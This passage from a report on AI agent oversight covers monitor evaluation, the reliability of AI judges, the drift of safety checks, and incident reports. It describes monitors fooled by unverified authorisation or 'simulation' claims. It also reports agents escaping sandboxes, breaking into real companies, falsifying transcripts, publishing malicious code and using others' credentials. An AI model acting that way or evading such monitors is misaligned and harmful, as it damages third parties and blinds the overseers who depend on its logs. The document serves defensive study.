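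Hu tested whether the note disappears in ordinary operation by passing marked claims through one model that summarised them and another that shortened them for storage. Three monitors then approved between 57% and 81% of the risky actions, compared with 5% or less when they received the original note. They also stopped rejecting harmless actions, which they had previously rejected between 47% and 100% of the time. A tester who measured only false alarms would therefore have concluded that the monitors had improved.

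A better summariser kept wording about the claim's status 98% of the time, but it often stated the authorisation as a fact and moved the caveat to the end. One monitor still approved 43% of the risky actions, and another approved 48%.

As a remedy, Hu tested an instruction to accept only verified authorisation. It eliminated the effect in two Qwen models but increased it in a smaller one, and Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many harmless requests even when their authorisation was verified. Putting the status in a structured field of the text also gave uneven results, with one summariser preserving the field in more than 80% of cases and the other in 10%.

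Hu recommends that the harness carry the status separately and that the monitor read it from there, but did not build such a system. Santos-Grueiro's gates similarly look up the approval themselves. Most of Hu's monitors were small models well behind the current best, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a stronger monitor would perform, but the test is easy to repeat on one by submitting the same action with and without the note.

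### PolicyGuard's errors, found by hand

A monitor that reads the original conversation avoids errors caused by a bad summary, but it can still misjudge what it reads. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a model that reviews each tool call that would change a customer's record. The model reads the conversation, the company's policy and a checklist, then either allows the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing.

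PolicyGuard was tested on 50 simulated airline tasks, with GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each serving as both agent and checker. In 24 tasks the agent should refuse the customer's request, and in the other 26 it should make a change. Across the three models, PolicyGuard allowed two of the 37 calls that agents attempted on the refusal tasks.

Kang and colleagues examined both by hand and found that they were errors. In one, PolicyGuard accepted the agent's statement that a gift card would cover a fare difference, but the airline's software rejected the payment because the balance was too low. In the other, it accepted the agent's claim that a certain flight existed, but the software found no such flight. Neither call changed anything, and both tasks received full marks in all four trials, so the errors did not show up in the benchmark's scores.

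PolicyGuard wrongly blocked the agent in two of the cases examined, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one, it rejected a customer's clear confirmation because it was a full sentence instead of the single word "yes". In the other, it required the agent to offer insurance again, with the price and benefits, to a customer who had already declined it. The agent completed each task in all four trials without PolicyGuard, but with it completed one task once and the other twice.

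The insurance error matches a fault in the checklist, which a language model had written from the policy. A manual audit found that the checklist covered 34 of the policy's 43 requirements exactly, eight partly and one not at all. The checklist also gave the wrong free baggage allowance. A model had reviewed the checklist as part of the writing process but left these errors in place.

The hand-checked cases do not give an overall error rate. PolicyGuard blocked 352 of the 784 calls on tasks where the agent was supposed to make a change. Many of those blocks may have been correct, because an agent can attempt the right change before the customer has agreed to it. To measure false blocks, someone would have to label each call separately instead of giving every call in a task the same label.

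### A second model or ordinary code?

Kang and colleagues also tested ToolGuard, a set of Python checks that a model generated from the same policy. The checks have access to the proposed call but not the conversation. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed correctly in all four trials.

| Agent | No checker | ToolGuard (code) | PolicyGuard (model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
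| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The difference may depend more on what each checker could see than on whether it was a model. Of the 43 requirements, 29 depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups, such as whether the customer agreed to the price. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a version of PolicyGuard that had no checklist, the agent made the required change in none of 104 runs, compared with 26% when the checker could read the conversation. If a harness recorded the customer's agreement in a fixed form, ordinary code could check that too.

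Code has clear advantages when a rule is precise. It gives the same answer every time, testers can plant faults in it, and developers can sometimes prove things about it, as with Cedar. It is also unaffected by persuasive text. When simulated customers falsely claimed a supervisor's approval, PolicyGuard's agent handled 87.5% of refusal tasks correctly in all four trials, down from 100% but still above the 75% without a checker. Both of PolicyGuard's false passes concerned facts that a simple database lookup could settle, and the airline's ordinary software caught them.

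A model is more useful than code when a rule depends on what someone meant. For the backups, the administrator should use code to block any deletion in the protected folder. She could use a model to judge from her instructions whether she meant to keep a log that the agent wants to delete.

When the same model serves as agent and checker, the two roles may share blind spots and miss the same actions. A separate check still seemed to help. With the same policy and checklist, GPT 5.4 succeeded in all four trials on 50% of the tasks when the agent reviewed its own calls, and on 58% when a separate GPT 5.4 checker reviewed them. The difference is only four tasks, so this is weak evidence. With the smaller GPT 5.4-mini as checker, the figure was 52%.

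### Checking AI judges against people

Researchers often use a model as a judge to label thousands of test cases. If the judge's labels are wrong, the sensitivity researchers calculate for a monitor will also be wrong. To test the judge, they can have people label some of the same cases without seeing its answers.

The simple percentage of agreement can mislead when harm is rare. Two judges that each flag 1% of cases at random will agree on about 98% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

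κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 for the two random judges and 1 for perfect agreement.

Good AI judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labelled 90 model responses for rule violations, with two people labelling each response. The AI judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), close to the agreement among the people. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two AI judges from different companies with three people on 80 examples of safe or unsafe model output. A judge and a person gave the models' reasoning the same score on a five-point scale 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.9% for two people.

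Both comparisons concern text that models wrote, and judging whether an agent's action was safe may be harder. *Chain of Risk* also used a balanced sample. If a judge does well on that sample, most of its alarms could still be false in a log where one action in 1,000 is harmful.

AI judges of agents' work have also done well, though on questions other than safety. In *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how well agents respond to a computer break-in, three AI judges closely matched a human expert (κ = 0.94, using a version of the statistic for numerical scores). The judges showed little sign of favouring models from their own family. But the choice of judge can make a large difference. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), a study of agents' memory, compared three judges with the majority view of ten people on 100 cases. Claude matched the majority in 99 cases, Qwen in 79 and DeepSeek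 in 58.

Without human labels, disagreement between judges shows that something is wrong but not which judge to trust. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges often gave contrasting verdicts on the same input, and that how much they disagreed depended on the safety criterion. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three judges from different model families were unanimous on only about 22% of roughly 280,000 responses.

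Judges from the same family do not always agree. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), two Claude models chose the same label for 81% of 51,279 messages about teamwork. Hu had two Qwen models label 250 shortened notes by whether the warning had survived, and their agreement was low (κ = 0.088). The larger model labelled 163 of the notes as having lost the warning, and the smaller one never used that label. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which come from different companies, reached a κ of 0.87 on the same notes.

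Hu used no human labels here, so even the two strong models might make the same mistake. Still, using the weaker judges would have changed the findings. On a separate sample of summaries, GPT-4o-mini classified 75% as having lost the warning, while the two strong models classified only 10% to 13% that way.

### OpenAI's monitoring in operation

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a monitoring system for the company's own agents. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the system covers every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error), every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers all internal use of Codex.

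NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes the system's four layers. Small classifiers first look for worrying patterns in the agent's internal activity. A model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the events. For sensitive work, a further step compares the conversation with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person. Monitoring of internal Codex use and of the most advanced models' training skips the classifiers and starts with the reviewing model.

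OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag, to find what they miss. In the example above, a 5% sample would contain two or three of the 50 harmful actions that the failing monitor missed each month. Sampling is much slower than planting 100 cases, but the sample can include kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant.

The reviews happen after the agent has acted. For internal Codex use and advanced training, the reviewing model runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is working towards a review at least every 30 minutes. Where paging is switched on, the most urgent alerts usually reach a person within another 15 minutes. Once someone decides to stop a job, a separate system called Control Room prevents further model output within 35 seconds, according to *Stopped in 35 secs*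 (Raj, 2026). This is fast enough to interrupt an attack that lasts hours. But an agent can delete a folder of backups in less than a second, so the gate and the sandbox are still needed to prevent that.

False alarms limit how OpenAI can use the alerts. Diario TI reports that only alerts from training its most advanced models can page someone at any hour. Others page people only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex use. The worked example shows why this is hard to avoid. If 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful and the monitor catches 95% of them, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% before even half the alerts were real.

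OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. In one test, it replayed an incident from July 2026 in which its agents escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI had strengthened the system in response to this incident, so the replay is good evidence that it would catch a repeat but weak evidence that it would catch a different attack. In a more informative live case in September, the monitors flagged another escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

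OpenAI says that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model catch significantly more than those built on two related models, partly because it tuned the instructions for Sol. It does not give detection rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how many incidents the system is likely to miss. Outside testers found gaps in the coverage of an earlier version of the system.

### Rare and unfamiliar harms

A high overall sensitivity can hide a weakness in one category. Suppose a test set of 1,000 harmful actions includes only five in which an agent copies itself to another machine, and the monitor catches all five. That result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 45% for that kind of action, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

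Labelled test cases can measure a monitor's sensitivity only to the kinds of harm they represent. IT Brief UK reports that in March 2026 OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how much its monitors missed in open-ended real use. Nobody has a complete list of the harmful actions in that traffic. A test result may also stop applying after an upgrade to the agent's model.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested, and that some respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A monitor that is itself a model might likewise treat planted cases differently from real ones. Planted cases should therefore work better when they are taken from recorded incidents than when they are invented, provided the monitor's developers did not use the same incidents to improve it.

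If training penalises an agent whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the agent may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping, which would lower the monitor's sensitivity. OpenAI tries to prevent this by leaving the training reward unchanged when a monitor raises an alert.

OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for unfamiliar failures by trying many ways of making a model misbehave. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Testers can then check whether the monitors would have caught these failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes using reasoning models to look for signs of trouble in users' responses. This could reveal a harm that no tester imagined, but only after it happened and only if the user noticed.

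## Studies of how checks weaken as agents and software change

A test shows how a gate, log or monitor worked on the day of the test. Afterwards, people update the harness, switch to a newer model and edit the rules. A check that nobody has touched can gradually stop fitting the agent, software or policy it was built for, a process known as drift.

### How thoroughly developers test their harnesses

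An update can break a safety check without anyone noticing if the developers' tests barely exercise it. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured these tests in ten popular open-source agents. They focused on the code that handles the model's output, for example by reading a tool call or deciding whether to run it, which made up 22% of an agent's code on average. The table shows five of the ten agents.

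| Agent | Lines of this code that the tests run | Planted faults that the tests notice |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 93% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 68% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 53% |
| OpenHands | 55% | 42% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 4% |
| Average of all ten | 44% | 34% |

About 38% of the planted faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran, but the tests still passed.

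Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 points where this code chooses between paths. The tests tried every outcome at 26% of these points and no outcome at 50%. Coverage was best where a policy makes the choice, with every outcome tried at 15 of 30 points, though with so few points the true share could be from 31% to 69%. The researchers suggest that policy decisions are easier to test because a test can replace the policy with a stand-in that returns any answer the developer wants. Such a test can show that the harness handles a refusal correctly, but it doesn't check whether the real policy would refuse.

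The tests tried every outcome at only 18% of the points that handle recovery from errors. This is worrying because such code may determine whether a harness fails open or closed when its gate crashes.

Kimi Code's developers have reusable tools that imitate a model's replies and the systems around the agent, which makes new tests easier to write. OpenClaw's tests also use many imitations, but its developers assemble them less systematically. The low scores elsewhere therefore seem to reflect how developers work more than limits on what they can test. Xiong and colleagues examined only one version of each agent, so they can't say whether testing is getting better or worse.

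### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that five open-source coding harnesses published between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. Most coding agents of this type update themselves or press the user to update, so the administrator's harness could change several times between two weekly clean-up jobs.

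Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured the effect of these updates by keeping the model fixed and changing only the harness. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks, twice each. The success rate varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend. The average number of tokens (the units of text for which users pay) rose by more than 70%, from 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones.

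Qwen Code has more than 300 automated tests, and the changes that Ben Sghaier and colleagues linked to these regressions passed every automated check. For example, release 0.1.5, published a day after 0.1.4, succeeded equally often but used 52% more tokens and made 45% more tool calls. Its developers rewrote the search tools and changed how the model receives tool output. None of the project's tests measured how well the agent did on realistic tasks or how much it cost to run.

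The study measured quality and cost, not safety, and doesn't show that any release weakened a permission rule. It calls changes to Qwen Code's security code low-risk only because they didn't reduce success or raise costs.

Still, the results show that an update can change an agent's actions even when the model stays the same. After release 0.1.5, a safety gate would have received 45% more requests, and probably a different mix, so a miss rate measured on the old requests might no longer apply.

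### A recorded table of verdicts

Having many tests doesn't guarantee that the checks work. Joshi's harness has 1,126 test files, yet 14 of the 30 items in his self-assessment did not hold. Of the nine items about permissions and trust, three held, four did not and two were untested. For some of these items, Joshi had tested each rule separately but not confirmed that the rules worked together.

The 14 failures came from 12 distinct observations, because one fault can cause several items to fail. Joshi also ran the harness in only one mode, in which a program imitated the model.

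To detect changes in a gate, Joshi recommends recording its verdicts in a table, which may have thousands of entries. After every change to the harness, a program submits the same requests again and lists every verdict that differs. Someone must approve each difference and explain which decision led to it before the new verdict replaces the old one. Joshi doesn't specify who approves, but the approver should be a person, because an agent that edited the gate could approve its own mistake.

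Suppose a developer changes how the administrator's gate reads folder names, so that it recognises a second name for the backups folder. A few rows of the table might look like this:

| Request | Old verdict | New verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an old log | Allow | Allow | None needed |
| Delete an old backup | Deny | Deny | None needed |
| Delete an old backup, using the folder's second name | Allow | Deny | Approve, as this was the purpose of the change |
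| Delete an old backup in a subfolder | Deny | Allow | Reject, as this is a new false allow |
| Delete an old log about the backup program | Allow | Deny | Reject, as this is a new false denial |

With ordinary tests, a developer in a hurry might change the expected answers until everything passes. Having to explain each difference makes that harder, although a list of hundreds of differences would tempt people to approve them without reading.

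Rerunning the table cannot reveal a mistake that was there from the start, such as the gate wrongly allowing the deletion in the third row. The table also contains only the requests that someone thought to include, so Joshi adds a test that goes through every tool, command and setting in the harness and fails if any lacks a declared rule. This stops developers from adding a new tool without deciding what the gate should do with it.

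A solver such as Cedar's can compare two policies on every possible request, while a table covers only a sample of those requests. But the table also detects changes in the code around the policy, such as the code that reads folder names.

Joshi gives no results for the verdict table, so its ability to catch real mistakes is unknown, but he tested a similar recording of his harness's requests, messages and output. It detected the faults he planted, and each run took about four minutes, which is fast enough to repeat after every change. The recording has to be identical whenever the code is unchanged, or false differences will hide the real ones. Joshi achieved this by replacing the clock and random numbers with fixed versions.

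### Rules that agents write after a failure

Some agents can edit their own instructions. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent proposes a new rule after a failure and a separate program determines whether to keep it. Where possible, the program applies the new rule and replays up to three earlier failures and up to two cases in which the agent had done something well. It scores each case on several measures from 0 to 1. The rule becomes permanent only if it raises the score it was meant to fix by at least 0.05 in one case and lowers no score by 0.05 or more.

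Of the 383 rules the program rejected after replays, 211 (55%) had fixed the original problem but made something else worse. A test of only the original problem would have accepted all 211. Some of the apparent damage may have been due to chance, because agents vary from run to run and Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same result.

Rules can also conflict. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, and testing each pair separately would take a long time, so the harness uses a regression guard that replays all the stored cases with every active rule in force. The guard reports a failure if any score falls by 0.05 or more, however much the others improve. This check resembles Joshi's table but uses scores instead of verdicts.

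The scores measured how reliably the agent completed its tasks, so the guard might not reject an unsafe rule. A rule that let the agent delete files without asking might even raise the agent's scores. Tayebati and colleagues note that the guard could also use safety or permission signals. The administrator could add known-deny probes to the stored cases, so that any rule that led to a forbidden deletion would fail. The guard would still miss damage that doesn't show up in its stored cases, and it is designed for an agent that isn't trying to get around it.

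### Rules that outlive their failures

People also add rules after failures, and often never remove them. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records 118 failures by AI agents in a personal collection of notes and scripts, nearly all within six weeks. Twenty-three failures led to a new or revised written rule, and 38 led to changes in code or configuration, such as an automated check.

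Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then replayed five of the failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the fix and three times without. The agent finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those the failure didn't happen even without the fix. In the fourth, the agent again forgot to update a number in the documentation, and an automated check stopped the mistake every time. On an older model, a written rule about time estimates did not change the agent's overestimates.

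These results are a good reason to re-test old instructions, which take up space in the model's input, but not to delete a rule that protects backups. Three runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%, by the same calculation as the rule of three. A deny rule in the gate takes little effort to keep, and it might be needed again after the next model upgrade. For code that compensates for a weak model, such as prompts to try again after an empty reply, Joshi similarly suggests measuring after each model change whether it still helps.

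Outdated documentation was the most common failure, accounting for 48 of the 118 cases, although 35 of those 48 were found on a single audit day. Each new automated check blocked one form of outdated documentation, and a different form appeared within one to nine days. These errors can affect safety because agents rely on documentation. For example, if a note gives the old location of the backups, an agent may treat the new location as an ordinary folder.

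A monthly audit by a language model helped only partly. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested it on 47 known outdated statements, Sonnet 5.5 found about half of them per run on average. At least 93% of its findings were correct, so the administrator could trust most of them but could not assume that the statements it didn't flag were up to date.

### How controls can weaken together

The checks around an agent also depend on the people who set permissions, review code and respond to alerts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies this wider system by applying three methods of hazard analysis to an imaginary AI developer whose staff use coding agents. The researchers based this developer on public documents from real companies.

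Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis looks for gaps in how an organisation plans to control something. The companies' public documents describe limits on agents' commands but don't name anyone responsible for keeping those limits up to date. They name a role that can expand the use of a model before an audit, but no matching role that can reduce it. The companies may have assigned these jobs internally.

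Analysts use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for instructions that are missing, wrong or badly timed. For example, an alert might work properly but reach someone too late to stop the agent.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method is a way to study how ordinary variation can lead to harm even when no part has failed. Carlucci and colleagues used it to identify four ways that safeguards could weaken.

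The first is correlated drift, in which several checks weaken together because the same policies shape the developer's instructions, the agent's permissions, code review and monitoring. Under pressure to work faster, staff may grant more exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged as the amount of code grows. These decisions all reduce safety, even though each can be reasonable on its own.

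Suppose four safeguards each miss 10% of harmful changes, and their misses are independent. All four will miss one harmful change in 10,000. If one safeguard weakens and misses 20%, that rises to two in 10,000, and if all four weaken this much, it rises to 16. Shared blind spots would make these figures higher.

Limited human attention adds to the problem. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that people in Anthropic's monitoring process review about 30 summaries a week. If that number stays the same while the agents' work doubles, the share that people review will halve.

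A model upgrade can open a gap much faster, because the agent's behaviour changes at once while its monitor may still be tuned to the old model. Carlucci and colleagues argue that when a model's abilities exceed what the safeguards were designed for, the company should strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The administrator could first test the monitor on the new model's actions, and give that model fewer permissions until the monitor passes.

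Code written by agents can also become the standard for judging later code. An agent's work enters the codebase, where the agent reads it before its next task and reviewers use it as an example of normal code. If the agent also writes the tests, the tests may repeat its mistakes. Suppose it always overlooks the subfolders in the backups folder. After some months, the gate, its tests and its documentation could all be written as if only the main folder needs protection. Test cases that people write independently, based on the original policy, could expose the mistake.

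In the last pattern, a reviewer who reads the explanation an agent submits with its code may look for evidence that the code does what the agent intended, and overlook other effects. If the agent describes a change as tidying up folder names, the reviewer might not notice that the change also removes protection from subfolders. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this can happen even to careful reviewers with plenty of time. A company could test the idea by planting faults in code and showing the agent's explanation to only half of the reviewers.

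All four patterns are hypotheses, because Carlucci and colleagues worked from public descriptions of how companies are supposed to operate and did not observe drift at any company. They used a language model to suggest possible patterns and discarded two, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they assumed. Their analysis leaves out agents that deliberately try to defeat the safeguards.

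A company would need measurements over time to tell whether drift is happening. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of permission exceptions, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the delay between an alert and a response. They recommend publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because details about gaps in monitoring could help an attacker.

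### A safety-analysis tool that analysed itself

Hazard analysis takes a lot of work, so researchers have started using language models to draft it. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) point out that these tools can fail too. They built a tool that performs System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, and then used STPA to analyse this class of tools.

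Tetteh and colleagues wrote eight principles for running a tool and 21 for the analyses it produces, based on observed hazards such as model calls that nobody logs, instructions that change between runs, and reports sent out with unresolved errors. They linked each principle to code that enforces it. For instance, the tool won't email a report with unresolved errors unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the block.

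One of the tool's checks had been faulty. It tested whether two models' analyses agreed, but it matched items only by name, so the tool reported complete disagreement when the models used different names for the same part of a system.

Tetteh and colleagues also asked the tool to analyse its own design. With two strong models, the results covered all eight principles for running the tool and 18 of the other 21, but with two weaker models they covered only three of the eight and 12 of the 21. The quality of a self-analysis therefore depends heavily on the model. A program scored the results by looking for particular words, which is a rough way to judge whether an analysis has identified a hazard.

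An early experiment suggested that giving the tool stronger principles made it identify more hazards in its own design. When Tetteh and colleagues repeated the test with fixed random settings, this effect disappeared, and the tool identified the most hazards when it received no principles.

### Agents that write the checks

Agents now write much of the software that companies use to control them. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic reported that share of its code contributions. Daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were more than 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line. The 90% figure covers all code, so the share for safety checks could differ. But with so much more code to review, reviewers' limited attention becomes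 a much more serious problem.

Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for agent harnesses. It found 122 bugs in current versions of the ten agents, including 88 that were previously unknown, and developers have confirmed 69. Its tests also detected 43 of 250 past bugs, while the best rival tool detected two. Because the tests missed the other 207, passing them doesn't show that a harness is free of bugs.

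The administrator can let an agent write tests for her gate as long as she has another way to judge them. She could plant faults that the agent doesn't know about and count how many its tests detect. She should also keep the table of approved verdicts where the agent can't edit it, since an agent that can change both the gate and the expected answers can make any mistake pass.

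## Incident reports and surveys of organisations

In the first seven months of 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking skills broke into the systems of real companies. The safeguards meant to contain them, such as an environment with no internet connection, had failed. The testers' reports show how checks fail outside experiments and how long a failure can last before anyone notices.

Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must find hidden information by exploiting weaknesses in a simulated system. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To measure a model's full ability, they switch off some of the filters used in the public version, so containing the agent depends largely on the test environment.

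### An internet connection that nobody tested

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environments, which came from the evaluation company Irregular, were online. Anthropic says neither company knew this, and blames a misunderstanding between them.

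Anthropic looked for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models on 21 July. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the open connection had gone unnoticed for about three months. In the most serious case, four runs attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially managed to contact had not noticed the incidents either.

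This first search missed a fourth incident, from January. It relied on AI agents, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across the overlooked set in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

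The scan found all four known incidents again, which was a useful test. But by the calculation behind the rule of three, that result is consistent with a scan that misses up to 53% of such incidents. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the scan, so they may have been easier to find than unfamiliar ones.

Google's Gemini had the same problem with the same contractor, Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May and that Irregular told the affected AI companies in late July. According to Google, the model stopped each time it detected it had reached a real company. Google worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process.

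Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how one scenario came to have a real target. Its engineers normally check that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but this time they missed a little-known website. Such a check can also go out of date as people register new web addresses. Irregular now calls for reviewing each evaluation again before every run.

Irregular's logs were hard to use because an agent in a hacking exercise is supposed to attack things, so ordinary monitoring tools flag most of its legitimate work. The real attacks occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

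Reviewing a small sample would have been unlikely to help. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review were harmful. If someone had read a random 1% of them, the chance of including even one harmful run would have been

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

A known-deny probe would have taken much less effort. Before the first run, a script on the agent's machine could have tried to open an ordinary web page. If the page had loaded, that would have revealed the open connection, whether or not an agent later used it.

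The script would also have needed the right expected answer. Sabin cites a source who said that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on their procedures, which left it unclear how each side expected evaluations with internet access to run. If Irregular's staff had believed the connection should be open, their own script would have passed. The script therefore has to test whether what the model is told about its internet access is true, and both companies have to agree in writing on what the model is told.

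### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A new classifier monitors the company's own high-risk evaluations. If an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

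Anthropic also asks outside testers who use its models with reduced safeguards to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access. They should first have the model look for ways out, under close supervision. They should also make sure the exercise has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it. Testers should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The old wording said that there was no internet access, which gave the models a reason to treat real websites as part of the simulation.

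Anthropic then tested several monitors on the first three incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. A new monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning afterwards missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitor accepted this. The monitors in Hu's experiment similarly approved actions because of an unverified claim of authorisation.

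Anthropic also made this mistake when it reported in July that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the transcripts with different evidence and examined the models' internal activity. It concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's own account. First reports of an incident are therefore better evidence of dates and configurations than of causes.

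### OpenAI's tested sandbox

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had tested the sandbox that failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the sandbox gave agents no direct internet access but let them use an internal service for installing software. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and reached the internet through it.

OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning during many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but it had not extended them to these evaluations. The dates below come from that account and from OpenAI's technical report.

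| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the software service. Around this time, an internal team notices forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an evaluation. On-call staff advise that it does not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the service fails, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes it offline |
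| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports a break-in |
| 19 July | Another alert starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |

The alert that exposed the break-in came 54 days after the first internet access. Much of that delay came from how people responded to warnings. A team had seen part of the problem in late May, and the alert of 27 June had led responders to the right evaluation, but the leaders who handled the incident in early July did not know about the messages between agents or understand what they meant.

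A test that stops once the monitor raises an alert would have missed this weakness. A company could find it by planting a serious alert without warning the people on call, then checking whether they stop the run. Anthropic had a related problem with its training environments, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

After the break-in, OpenAI extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to evaluations like these. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

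OpenAI argues in its technical report that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. It is adding automated programs that regularly test whether its controls work, and is developing AI agents that keep trying to break them. It has not yet published how many faults these programs and agents find.

### Records that the agents had altered

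METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives another reason to compare logs with ground truth. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. Agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, so those transcripts did not match what the agents had done. The changes were small, but an investigator with only the transcripts would have had no independent way to tell which parts were accurate.

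The investigators also had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their figures are therefore estimates.

### Internet access that testers left open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents needed to download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. AISI relied on the agents to confine their attacks to the simulated network.

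In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to get it approved. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on someone being alert.

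The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The agents had been active for about three days before the alert, and AISI had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation itself.

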